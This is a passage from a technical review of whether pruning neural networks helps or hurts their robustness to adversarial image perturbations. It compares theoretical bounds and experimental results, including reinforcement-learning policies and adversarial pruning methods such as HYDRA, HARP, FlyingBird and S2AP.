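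Suppose a classifier has weights w = (4, 0.5) and μ₊ − μ₋ is also (4, 0.5). The ratio of w · (μ₊ − μ₋) to ‖w‖₁ is 3.61, and its ratio to ‖w‖₂ is 4.03. Pruning the small weight makes both ratios 4.00, which helps slightly against an attacker who can shift every value but hurts slightly against one limited by total distance. The formula for r∞ is only an upper limit, so a larger value allows more robustness but doesn't guarantee it.

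Guo and colleagues tested ten linear classifiers that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s and found that sparser classifiers tended to be more accurate under the FGSM attack. But the average distance to the nearest decision boundary, as estimated by the DeepFool attack, fell from 2.0103 to 2.0009 after the first round of pruning.

For deep networks, they proved a bound on L itself. They assumed that pruning removes each weight in layer j at random with probability αⱼ, independently of the others, and that the remaining weights stay fixed. The average of L over these random masks then satisfies

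E[L] ≤ c · (1 − η(α₁, …, α_{d−1}; x)),

where d is the number of layers, c depends only on the dense network's weights, and η grows as any hidden layer becomes sparser.

This reduction comes from η, which in the proof is a lower bound on the probability that every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero. A network in that state has L = 0 near x because it ignores the image, so it cannot classify either. That state is also extremely unlikely at ordinary sparsities, because the proof counts a unit's output as zero only if the unit has lost all its active inputs. At 90% sparsity, a unit with 150 active inputs loses all of them with probability 0.9¹⁵⁰, or about one in seven million, and the same has to happen to every unit in the layer. The theorem therefore gives almost no support to the claim that moderate pruning makes a working network more robust.

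### Moderate and excessive sparsity

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, although they violate both of its assumptions. Guo and colleagues removed the smallest weights instead of random ones and retrained the network after each round. They trained ten copies of each of four networks without adversarial examples: the small networks LeNet-300-100 and LeNet-5 on MNIST, and a VGG-like network and ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. As sparsity rose, accuracy under FGSM attacks increased, as did the size of the perturbation DeepFool needed to change a prediction, until the networks became too sparse.

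Robustness could fall sharply before clean accuracy did. Guo and colleagues also tested two very sparse networks from an earlier pruning paper that two of them co-wrote, along with the dense originals.

| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy under FGSM | Average DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.63% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.21% | 38.23% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.87% | 2.72 |
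| LeNet-5 | 99.07% | 67.91% | 1.74 |

The sparse LeNet-5 did worse under both FGSM and DeepFool. The sparse LeNet-300-100 gained almost 12 points under FGSM, but DeepFool could fool it with a 20% smaller change to the input. Both results can be true because the two attacks measure the size of a change differently, but a developer who ran only FGSM would have missed the drop in robustness to DeepFool.

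Robustness also rose and then fell as activations became sparser. When Guo and colleagues added a penalty that pushed more of LeNet-300-100's units towards zero, accuracy under FGSM rose from 28.62% with 45% of the units inactive to 39.93% with 76% inactive. With 95% inactive it fell to 20.98%, although clean accuracy was still 97.96%.

### Removing filters and layers

In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) tested whether structured pruning has a similar benefit. They pruned naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks once, fine-tuned them for 200 epochs on the unaltered training images, and attacked them with FGSM at 8/255. They also covered the centre of each image with a square of zeros, a change that does not depend on the network. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the dense network, in percentage points.

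| Network | Removed | FGSM | Covered centre | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | Filters | +3.68 | +2.76 | +0.60 |
| ResNet56 | Layers | +3.20 | +1.06 | +0.84 |
| ResNet56 | Both | +0.36 | +4.62 | −0.60 |
| MobileNetV2 | Filters | +0.64 | +3.35 | +0.37 |
| MobileNetV2 | Layers | +1.44 | +2.12 | +0.15 |
| MobileNetV2 | Both | +1.05 | +2.56 | +0.17 |
| VGG16 | Filters | −2.21 | +4.86 | +0.89 |

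Pruning raised ResNet56's accuracy under FGSM by 3.00 to 4.29 points with each of five criteria for choosing filters. Networks of the pruned shape trained from random weights also improved, by 1.64 or 3.64 points depending on how long they trained, so the gain did not depend much on the inherited weights. This fits the idea that a smaller network overfits less. However, the pruning was mild, removing only about 10% of ResNet56's filters.

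Jordao and Pedrini present pruning as a possible defence, but the accuracies they report are low. Under FGSM, the dense ResNet56 classified 21.60% of the images correctly and the pruned one 25.28%. FGSM was the only attack they used that relied on the network's gradients. A network can do better against this single-step attack just because its loss curves more, and PGD may still fool it, so the gain of 3.68 points does not show that pruning makes a network robust. Ye and colleagues' naturally trained ResNets had 0.00% accuracy under PGD, so they had no robustness to that attack for pruning to preserve.

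The results on common image corruption are more convincing. Pruning filters from ResNet-50 raised its accuracy by 1.14 points on ImageNet-C and by 3.15 points on clean images. These gains support the claim that pruning acts as regularisation, but ImageNet-C contains no adversarial images.

### Several attacks and nine pruning methods

Naturally trained networks can be compared under PGD if the perturbation limit is small enough that the attack doesn't fool them on every image. Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) took this approach in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, with four network designs and nine pruning methods. The methods removed individual weights, filters or kernels (the part of a filter that reads one input channel), either at random or by magnitude. Each round removed half of the remaining weights, and training then continued. The attacks limited the number of changed pixels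 (L₀), the Euclidean distance from the original image (L₂) or the change to each pixel value (L∞).

The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, after unstructured magnitude pruning across all layers.

| Test | Dense | 75% sparsity | 87.5% sparsity | 93.75% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.57% | 86.58% | 86.82% | 86.01% |
| L₀ attack, limit 70 | 47.66% | 46.17% | 38.67% | 25.08% |
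| L₂ attack, limit 20 | 34.45% | 32.73% | 30.86% | 23.59% |
| PGD, limit 1/255 | 34.77% | 34.69% | 25.78% | 15.78% |

Pruning to 75% sparsity was nearly harmless. At 93.75%, clean accuracy was still slightly higher than the dense network's, but accuracy under PGD attack had fallen by more than half, a loss that measuring clean accuracy alone would have missed.

The one exception to this pattern was under the L₂ attack, where some form of filter pruning beat the dense ResNet-18 even at high sparsity. Merkle and colleagues do not explain this result. They suggest that, in general, mild pruning removes weights that contribute disproportionately to a network's "blind spots", regions with little training data where adversarial examples may lie. They did not test this idea.

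The small gains at low sparsity should be treated with caution. Merkle and colleagues averaged results over five training runs, but they attacked the ResNet-18 on only 256 images, so a difference of one or two points amounts to a few images per run. They also relied on gradient-based attacks, assuming that pruning does not make gradients misleading. Their PGD attack was limited to perturbations of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit, yet it still reduced the dense network's accuracy to 34.77%. Their results show that mild pruning preserves the little resistance a naturally trained network has, which is a much weaker finding than showing that the pruned network is usefully robust.

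### Regularisation during adversarial training and across domains

Adversarially trained networks provide a better test of whether pruning harms robustness, because the dense network has some robustness to lose. These networks often do much better on attacked training images than on attacked test images, a difference called the robust generalisation gap. In *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022), making the network sparse narrowed this gap while keeping clean and robust accuracy competitive with dense training, whether the mask was fixed or changed during training. This supports the view that pruning acts as a regulariser more directly than FGSM results on naturally trained networks do. A narrower gap is not a benefit in itself, though, because it can also result from lower accuracy on the attacked training images.

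Regularisation might also help a network on data from a new domain, such as drawings instead of photographs. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) compares the gradients that each weight receives from several training domains. The method tends to keep weights whose gradients point in the same direction and remove those whose gradients point in opposite directions. At 40% sparsity, the pruned networks were more accurate on unseen domains than the dense ones. At 80%, they were slightly less accurate, keeping over 98% of the dense networks' accuracy. Sazdar and colleagues also report greater resistance to adversarial changes. Since their method selects weights specifically for domain shift, these results do not show that sparsity alone is protective.

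### A certified bound for reinforcement learning

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) make the strongest theoretical claim in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy observes the state of its surroundings, chooses actions and learns from rewards. The attacker changes each observation by at most ε, but the surroundings still respond according to their true state. V(s) is the expected total reward from state s without an attack, and Ṽ(s) is the expected total under the best possible attack, so V(s) − Ṽ(s) is the expected reward lost to the attack.

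The proof assumes a feedforward policy network with activation functions that have finite Lipschitz constants. The network outputs either the mean of a normal distribution with fixed covariance Σ, or scores for a finite set of actions. The proof then proceeds in five steps:

1. An earlier result bounds the cost of the attack by α times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance. Here α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]R_max, where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.
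2. The change in action probabilities is at most c times the change in the network's output. For the normal distribution, c = 1/√(2πλ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. For a finite set of actions, c = 1/4.
3. The change in output is at most ε times the product of the Lipschitz constants of all the layers. For a weight matrix W, this constant is its spectral norm ‖W‖₂, the most that W can stretch an input.
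4. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A bound based on the largest row and column sums of absolute weights also holds. Pedley and colleagues use the smaller of the two for each layer and call the resulting product L̃.
5. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase either of these bounds. If θ′ is the pruned version of θ, then L̃(θ′) ≤ L̃(θ), and the cost of an attack on the pruned policy is at most α · c · L̃(θ′) · ε ≤ α · c · L̃(θ) · ε.

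The theorem is correct about the bound, but it does not justify the paper's title, because pruning can increase the true Lipschitz constant while the bound falls. For example, a layer whose weight matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of √2, or about 1.41. Pruning the −1 changes the second row to (1, 0) and raises the spectral norm to about 1.62, although the Frobenius norm falls from 2 to about 1.73. The removed weight had been limiting how far the layer could stretch some inputs. Pedley and colleagues note that a tighter, local version of their bound does not necessarily fall with pruning.

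The bound is also extremely loose. The experiments used γ = 0.99, which makes α about 19,800 R_max. With the policies' standard deviation of 0.1 and one task's perturbation limit of 0.075, the bound is about 5,900 × L̃ × R_max. But no attack can reduce the total discounted reward by more than 200 R_max, because that reward lies between −100 R_max and 100 R_max. The bound is therefore informative only if L̃ is below about 0.034, which would require a policy whose output changes by less than about a thirtieth of any change in its observations.

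A policy can satisfy the bound perfectly and be useless. If pruning removes every weight, L̃ is zero and the attack costs nothing, because the policy pays no attention to what it observes. Pedley and colleagues address this with another theorem about regret, the shortfall in reward compared with some reference policy π̄:

Reg_attack(θ′; π̄) ≤ Reg_clean(θ; π̄) + α · c · S · ‖θ − θ′‖ + α · c · L̃(θ′) · ε.

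Reg_clean(θ; π̄) is the dense policy's shortfall without an attack. The term containing S bounds the damage from pruning, where S measures how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the weights and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the size of the removed weights. The term containing L̃ bounds the damage from the attack. More pruning raises the bound on pruning damage and lowers the bound on attack damage, so the theorem does not rule out that pruning makes the attacked policy worse overall.

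### Results on hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah

Pedley and colleagues tested these ideas on three simulated robots: the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker2d and the running halfcheetah. For most of training, they alternated pruning with weight updates, so the theorem's assumption of fixed weights no longer held. They ran four attacks, including random changes and a search for observations that would shift the policy's actions the most. The dense baseline had already been trained to resist altered observations.

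The robots tolerated different amounts of pruning. Hopper became more robust up to about 40% sparsity, after which its ordinary performance declined. Walker2d's robustness rose at first but collapsed beyond 50%. Halfcheetah kept its ordinary performance up to about 70%. Pedley and colleagues attribute these differences to the robots' dynamics, since halfcheetah moves more smoothly and walker2d is less stable.

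Each pruning method's "sweet spot" is the sparsity with the best average of ordinary and attacked performance. The table gives the results for magnitude pruning, with the dense policy's reward set to 1.

| Robot | Sweet spot | Reward without attack | Average reward under attack | Worst run under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.92 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 | 0.53 |
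| Halfcheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 | 1.00 |

The average gains are substantial, but the best sparsities do not match the ranges in the paper's summary, which are 30–50% for walker2d and 50–70% for halfcheetah. Choosing the best sparsity from the results of only five runs also tends to exaggerate the gain. The worst-run figures come from separately chosen sparsities (30% for hopper and walker2d, 98% for halfcheetah). Pedley and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the gains do not depend on lucky runs, yet the worst walker2d run earned about half the baseline reward. Moderate pruning may often help these policies, but it can clearly hurt some.

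### Sensitive directions in compressed networks

The small matrix above shows that robustness depends on how weights are arranged as well as on their total size. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) develops this point for structured compression. A layer is compressible there if a few of its units, or a few directions in its weight matrix, account for most of its total weight. Such a layer is easy to prune, but it also gives an attacker a few powerful directions to exploit.

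The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches inputs along its main directions, and their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm. Suppose a layer has 100 such directions and a Frobenius norm of 10. If all the directions are equally strong, the layer stretches no input by more than a factor of 1. If a single direction holds all the strength, the factor is 10. More generally, if k directions dominate a layer of width h and the others hold a share e of the sum of the singular values, then

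‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − h·e²)/k) · ‖W‖_F.

When e is close to zero, having fewer dominant directions raises the minimum stretch. This is consistent with the bound of Pedley and colleagues because, although pruning reduces ‖W‖_F, it can also concentrate the remaining strength in fewer directions, and further training can make the remaining weights grow.

Barsbey and colleagues first tested the mechanism on a small MNIST network, holding its Frobenius norm constant while a penalty made it more compressible. Accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks lined up with the dominant directions and caused larger changes in the network's internal features. Robustness also fell in convolutional networks and transformers as they became more compressible. The standard ResNet-18 penalty, which also shrinks the weights, raised robustness slightly at very low strengths but lowered it at higher ones. The slight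 rise resembles the benefit of mild pruning in other experiments.

Barsbey and colleagues found that more compressible networks were less robust to adversarial attacks. They tested naturally trained networks at a quarter of the usual perturbation limits so that differences would be visible. The effect persisted at the full limits after adversarial training, which is stronger evidence. They also tested whether it carried over to a new task by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, then freezing its features and training a new final layer for CIFAR-10. The more compressible the original network was, the less robust it was on CIFAR-10. Linear fine-tuning can therefore pass on weaknesses in the frozen features.

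Most of these comparisons used compressible networks that had not been pruned, so they do not directly measure the effect of pruning. In one experiment, however, Barsbey and colleagues removed filters from adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. The compressible network withstood heavy pruning better than the ordinary one, but it did not match the unpruned ordinary network's clean or robust accuracy at any sparsity. Fine-tuning did not remove this disadvantage.

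### Do adversarial examples carry over to the pruned network?

An attacker may have access only to the dense network, for example when a company prunes a public model and installs it in a product. The attacker can then make adversarial examples on the public model and try them on the product. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2020), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, tested this with a LeNet-5 for MNIST and a small CIFAR-10 network. They attacked each pruned network directly, and also tried adversarial examples from the dense network on the pruned ones and vice versa.

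Adversarial examples usually transferred in both directions between the original and pruned networks when pruning was light or moderate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that pruning preserves most of a network's features, so both versions make similar mistakes. Networks trained separately have less in common. When Zhao and colleagues trained two LeNet-5 networks from different random weights, only 7% of DeepFool examples made on one fooled the other. For the CIFAR-10 network, the figure was 60%.

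The pruned networks resisted adversarial examples from the dense network slightly better at the sparsity just before clean accuracy began to fall. According to the detailed results, which contradict the paper's conclusion, adversarial examples made on the pruned networks no longer worked well on the dense one at extreme sparsity. By that point the pruned networks had lost so much clean accuracy that few developers would use them.

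This slight resistance does not show that a pruned network is hard to attack. In Jordao and Pedrini's experiments, the pruned ResNet56 classified 32.73% of images correctly when the FGSM examples were generated on the dense network, but only 25.28% when they were generated on the pruned network itself. The examples from the dense network were less effective because they were computed for slightly different weights. Anyone who can extract the pruned network from a phone or camera can avoid this mismatch by computing the gradients on that network directly.

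## The case that the pruning method decides

A developer can run the same attack before releasing a pruned network and use the results to decide which weights to keep. Magnitude pruning doesn't use this information. In *HYDRA* (2020), Sehwag, Wang and colleagues argue that removing the smallest weights works well with natural training but poorly on adversarially trained networks. Even the ADMM method, which prunes during adversarial training, ranks weights by size. If ranking by size causes much of the damage, choosing better which weights to remove could preserve more of a network's robustness, even when most of its parameters are pruned.

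### A robustness objective for the mask

In their 2024 survey, Piras and colleagues write the adversarial version of the pruning problem as

m* = arg min Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ ⊙ m, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ], over all masks m with at most k ones.

Adversarial pruning is the ordinary pruning problem with the loss measured on adversarial examples, as in adversarial training. The attack targets the pruned network θ ⊙ m, so changing the mask m changes the adversarial examples. Methods differ mainly in how they search for the mask. Piras and colleagues count 26 adversarial pruning methods, of which 15 prune after training, six before and five during.

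A small example shows why the two problems can have different answers. Suppose a classifier with two inputs classifies an image correctly when its score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. Let w₁ = 4, w₂ = 0.6, x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 1, and suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.3. Pruning must remove one weight.

| Weights kept | Score without attack | Most an attacker can subtract | Score under attack |
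|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.40 | 1.38 | 0.02 |
| 4 only | 0.80 | 1.20 | −0.40 |
| 0.6 only | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Magnitude pruning and a method that maximizes the score on the unaltered image both keep the weight of 4, which lets the attacker change the answer. If only the weight of 0.6 remains, the answer is correct with or without the attack.

A weight w that multiplies a helpful input x adds |w| × |x| to the score, but it also lets an attacker who can change the input by up to ε subtract |w| × ε. Its net contribution is |w|(|x| − ε), which is positive only if |x| is larger than ε. The sign doesn't depend on the size of the weight, so a small weight on a strong signal is worth keeping, while a large weight on a faint signal does the most harm. Deep networks have no such simple formula because their layers interact and the inputs vary from image to image, so adversarial pruning methods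 have to learn which weights help.

### HYDRA: learning a score for each weight

HYDRA gives each weight an importance score and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. It has five steps:

1. **Pretrain.** Train the dense network adversarially.
2. **Set the starting scores.** Each score is sᵢ = √(6/n) × θᵢ / max|θ|, where n is the number of inputs to each unit in the layer and max|θ| is the layer's largest absolute weight. Ranking a layer's weights by the size of these scores gives the same order as magnitude pruning.
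3. **Learn the scores.** Hold the weights fixed for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). For each batch, run the network with only the k highest-scoring weights, attack it with PGD, and adjust all the scores to reduce the adversarial loss.
4. **Prune.** Keep the k weights whose scores have the largest absolute values.
5. **Fine-tune.** Train the remaining weights adversarially, starting from their pretrained values.

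In the third step, a small change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the true gradient is zero. HYDRA therefore treats each mask entry as if it changed by the same amount as its score, and uses θⱼ × ∂L/∂(θⱼmⱼ) as the gradient for score j. The scores of weights outside the current mask also receive gradients, so those weights can return.

In the two-weight example, the importance scores start at 1 and 0.15, without the constant factor. The network at first uses only the weight of 4. The attacker lowers that weight's input from 0.2 to −0.1, so the weight contributes −0.4, while the unused weight would contribute 0.6. If the loss is minus the classifier's score and each step moves the importance scores by a tenth of the gradient, the large weight's importance score falls by 0.04 per step and the small weight's rises by 0.06. After nine steps they are 0.64 and 0.69, and the mask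 switches to the small weight.

Sehwag and colleagues compared several ways to obtain a sparse VGG-16 for CIFAR-10. The dense network had 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 74.7% / 45.6% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 34.4% / 24.6% |
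| Magnitude pruning | 78.8% / 47.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 63.2% / 34.1% |
| Learned scores, random start | 74.8% / 45.2% | 72.5% / 42.3% | 65.4% / 36.8% |
| Learned scores, start from weight size | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 73.2% / 41.7% |

Magnitude pruning and HYDRA started from the same dense network and both ended with adversarial fine-tuning, so the difference in their results comes mostly from which weights they removed. At 99% sparsity, magnitude pruning lost 17.8 points of robust accuracy and HYDRA lost 10.2. Across all three sparsities, HYDRA's learned scores avoided 43% to 52% of the loss from magnitude pruning. This supports the view that the method matters, but about half of the loss remained.

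The results also show that weight size is a useful first guess at which weights to keep. Scores that started from random values gave worse masks than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity. The final masks still left out most of the very small weights but, unlike magnitude pruning, kept some small weights in place of larger ones.

In a separate experiment, Sehwag and colleagues tested the effect of the mask alone. They took a naturally trained VGG-16 with 0% robust accuracy, learned scores for its weights on the adversarial loss, and removed half of the weights without any fine-tuning. The remaining subnetwork had 43.5% robust accuracy, although every weight in it came from natural training. The robustness came from the search for the mask rather than from sparsity itself, because the search was a form of adversarial training that switched weights on and off instead of changing their values.

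HYDRA helped less when whole filters were pruned. Removing half of VGG-16's filters lowered robust accuracy from 51% to 34.7% when the filters were chosen by size, and to 38.0% when they were chosen by HYDRA's scores.

### HARP: learning how much to prune in each layer

HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer, which can ruin a small layer. VGG-16's first layer has 1,728 weights, and at 99.9% sparsity an equal share leaves about two of them to pass on all the information in the image. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, describe a method called HARP that learns each layer's sparsity along with the scores. It minimises

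E[ max over δ of L(θ ⊙ M, x + δ, y) ] + γ · max{ K/(aN) − 1, 0 },

where M is the mask, N is the number of weights in the dense network, K is the number that remain and a is the target share. The second term penalises a network for having too many weights, but it doesn't reward going below the target. For a target of 1%, HARP starts with 10% of the weights in each layer, so the penalty is 0.10/0.01 − 1 = 9.

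Each layer has an adjustable number r that sets, through a smooth function, the fraction of its weights that remain. This fraction can't fall below a tenth of the target, so no layer disappears. The factor γ starts low so that the method can focus on robustness first. It then rises in steps until the network reaches its target size, after which the method fine-tunes the network adversarially.

Suppose a network has one layer of 1,000 weights and another of 99,000, and pruning must leave 1,000 in total. Equal sparsity leaves 10 weights in the small layer and 990 in the large one. HARP could instead leave 200 and 800, which gives the small layer twenty times as many weights and the large layer about 19% fewer. On VGG-16, HARP kept more of the first and last layers and pruned the middle ones more heavily.

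Zhao and Wressnegger also switched off each part of the method in turn. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten steps of PGD. The dense ResNet-18 scored 50.05% and the dense VGG-16 scored 47.60%.

| Network and sparsity | Layer shares only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 99% | 46.64% | 43.69% | 50.36% |
| VGG-16, 99% | 46.74% | 39.80% | 48.71% |
| ResNet-18, 99.9% | 27.54% | 35.92% | 39.39% |
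| VGG-16, 99.9% | 28.02% | 34.03% | 37.36% |

When the method sets only the share of weights to remove from each layer, it removes the smallest weights in that layer. At 99% sparsity this worked better than learning which weights to keep, so much of the apparent fault of magnitude pruning may come from removing the same share from every layer. The choice of individual weights mattered more only at 99.9%, where each layer has very few weights left.

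The combined method matched the dense networks at 99% sparsity, including under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 (45.58% against 45.30% for the dense network). But the pruned networks had 120 more epochs of adversarial training than the dense ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. The loss was much larger on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50's robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 28.79% before pruning to 22.57% at 90% sparsity.

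### FlyingBird: pruning and regrowing during training

HYDRA and HARP need a trained dense network, but FlyingBird, a method from *Sparsity Winning Twice*, starts with a random sparse mask and changes it during adversarial training. Every 2,000 training steps, it removes the smallest active weights and activates the same number of inactive ones, which start at zero. It chooses the inactive weights with the largest gradients, since they are all zero and can't be ranked by size. The gradient estimates how much the adversarial loss would fall if a weight moved away from zero. The share of weights that FlyingBird replaces begins at 50% and shrinks during training.

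The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack, with the sparse networks at 90% sparsity. "Best" is the stage of training with the highest robust accuracy on validation images, and "final" is the end of training.

| Network | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.10% | 43.61% |
| Smaller dense network with as many weights as the sparse ones | 46.81% | 45.48% |
| Random mask | 47.09% | 44.97% |
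| Random mask, layer sparsities from a formula | 49.74% | 48.05% |
| The same, with pruning and regrowth | 50.97% | 48.10% |

The four smaller networks have about the same number of weights, yet their best results differ by more than four points. This is good evidence that parameter count alone doesn't determine robustness. Choosing the layer sparsities added 2.65 points to the random mask's best result, and pruning and regrowth added another 1.23. By the end of training, the benefit of regrowth had almost vanished.

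A variant called FlyingBird+ also adjusts the total number of weights. It prunes more weights if the gap between robust accuracy on training and validation images widens in most of the recent epochs, and grows more if the validation loss stops changing. Its final robust accuracy was 49.27%. The final network may not have had exactly 90% sparsity, so part of the difference may come from its size.

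### Adversarial lottery tickets

Other methods look for an adversarial lottery ticket, usually by using adversarial training both to find the mask and to train the sparse network. Piras and colleagues report in their survey that pruning in one round or in several makes little difference. Wang and colleagues cite 2019 work by Cosentino and colleagues that found adversarial lottery tickets in simple models.

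The search may not need a robustness objective. Robust Bird, a method also from *Sparsity Winning Twice*, trains the dense network naturally for a few epochs and uses magnitude pruning to produce a trial mask after each one. Once several masks in a row are nearly the same, it stops searching and trains the sparse network adversarially. At 90% sparsity, the resulting ResNet-18 had 49.09% robust accuracy, compared with 49.31% when the search used a fully trained network, and it needed 85% less computation. On CIFAR-100, tickets from natural training beat those from adversarial training by up to 1.27 points.

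These results are evidence against the claim that choosing the mask for clean accuracy is the main problem. After the search, the sparse networks went through many epochs of adversarial training, which probably gave the remaining weights time to adapt. HYDRA's largest gains came at 99% sparsity, where fewer weights are left to adapt.

Some pruning methods never train the weights. They use the adversarial loss to learn a score for each weight in a randomly initialized network, then keep the highest-scoring weights at their random values. In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested one such method at 95% sparsity. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a ResNet-18 reached 34.90% robust accuracy, which is high for random weights, but a VGG-16 reached only 12.06%.

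### S2AP: making the search for scores more stable

Learning importance scores can be unstable because a tiny change in a score may push a weight across the cut-off and alter the mask. This happens in the two-weight example. After the ninth step, the network uses only the weight of 0.6, so the attacker has no reason to change the other input. The weight of 4 then appears to contribute 0.8, and its score rises by 0.08 per step, compared with 0.042 for the weight in use. The mask switches back two steps later, then switches again after one more step. In a real layer, thousands of weights may lie close to the cut-off.

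S2AP looks for scores that give a low adversarial loss even after a small change. Its objective is

min over s of [ max over z of L̂(θ ⊙ M(s + z, k)) ], with ‖zₗ‖ ≤ γ‖sₗ‖ for each layer l,

where L̂ is the adversarial loss, s is the list of scores, z is the change to them and M(s, k) is the mask that keeps the k highest-scoring weights. Here γ limits the size of the change, and the experiments used values between 0.001 and 0.0075. The structure resembles adversarial training, with an attack on the scores added to the attack on the images. For each batch, the method takes four steps:

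1. Attack the pruned network with PGD to produce adversarial images.
2. Take one gradient step to find a change z that raises the loss on those images, and shrink it in any layer where it exceeds the limit.
3. Compute the gradient at s + z and use it to update the scores.
4. Subtract z again.

The search returns the mask that had the lowest adversarial loss. In a flat region of the loss, weights near the cut-off can switch between kept and pruned without raising the loss much. Piras and colleagues measured flatness directly and found that S2AP increased it. The masks also tended to stay closer to the initial mask, although this stability doesn't necessarily make them good.

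They added S2AP to both HYDRA and HARP and tested the pruned networks with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, it rose in 20 of 24, but the changes ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 11.2.

Some of the gain may have nothing to do with the mask, because S2AP also changes the fine-tuning. S2AP favors weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, a technique that already improves robustness in dense networks. Piras and colleagues therefore also tested the masks before fine-tuning. For a VGG-16 at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, S2AP's mask raised HARP's robust accuracy from 24.22% to 36.41%. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of this difference, leaving 41.38% without S2AP and 42.04% with it.

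### Layer sensitivity and the role of fine-tuning

Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, calculate each layer's sparsity instead of learning it. They change one layer's weights, within a limit, in the direction that raises the adversarial loss. The increase in loss is the layer's sensitivity, and the share of channels they remove is inversely proportional to it, up to a maximum. Below that maximum, a layer with a sensitivity of 0.1 loses four times as large a share of its channels as a layer with a sensitivity of 0.4.

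In their experiments, the choice of fine-tuning also mattered far more than the choice between two pruning criteria. They pruned a ResNet-50 for Tiny-ImageNet with a common criterion that estimates how much the loss would rise without each channel. Robust accuracy under PGD was 7.46% with natural fine-tuning and 21.30% with adversarial fine-tuning. Adding layer sensitivity to the criterion raised the second figure to 25.26%, but that version removed slightly less of the network's computation (72.6% instead of 74.8%). With magnitude pruning, the three corresponding figures were 8.11%, 21.25% and 23.94%.

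Bai and colleagues conclude that the pruning criterion has little influence on the final network. Their evidence supports this for ordinary criteria, but they didn't test scores learned on the adversarial loss. They also removed whole channels, at much lower sparsities than those at which HYDRA gained most. Both their results and those for S2AP indicate that adversarial fine-tuning can make up for many differences between masks.

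### Costs and objections

All these methods depend on adversarial training, which takes most of their computing time, and the search for a mask adds relatively little. HYDRA learns scores for 20 epochs, with 100 epochs of training before and 100 after, so it takes about 10% longer than magnitude pruning with the same training. Sehwag and colleagues report that five epochs of learning scores already give large gains. S2AP lengthened the mask search for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 3.27 to 3.96 hours, an increase of 21%. At 90% sparsity, FlyingBird needs 82% fewer operations than dense adversarial training, but this shortens training only on hardware that can skip scattered zeros.

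A learned mask may also work well only against the attack used to learn it. In the two-weight example, lowering the attacker's limit from 0.3 to 0.05 makes the larger weight the better choice, because it then scores 0.60 under attack and the smaller one scores 0.57. In the benchmark of real networks by Piras and colleagues, the most robust pruning method also changed with the size of the perturbation.

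Sehwag and colleagues addressed part of this concern by using HYDRA with training methods that prove a network's robustness. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an image and guarantees, with high confidence, that no change within a certain limit can alter the majority answer. For VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, 54.4% of CIFAR-10 images had a correct and guaranteed answer with HYDRA, compared with 44.1% with magnitude pruning, for changes of up to 2/255. At 90% sparsity, HYDRA's advantage was only 1.1 percentage points. These gains can't come from a weak attack, because the guarantee covers every change within the limit, but it doesn't extend to larger changes or other kinds of attack.

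It is also unclear how much of this complexity is necessary, since Piras and colleagues found that papers on complex methods rarely compare them with simple magnitude pruning. Wang and colleagues' tests of one-step pruning at 90% sparsity provide some of the missing evidence. When they removed the smallest weights across all of VGG-16, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after retraining fell only from 44.68% to 44.36%, which left almost nothing for a complex method to recover. When they removed the smallest 90% in each layer instead, it fell to 41.98%. But in DenseNet-BC, which has much narrower layers, robust accuracy fell from 44.26% to less than 37% with either kind of magnitude pruning.

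## How far robustness depends on parameter count

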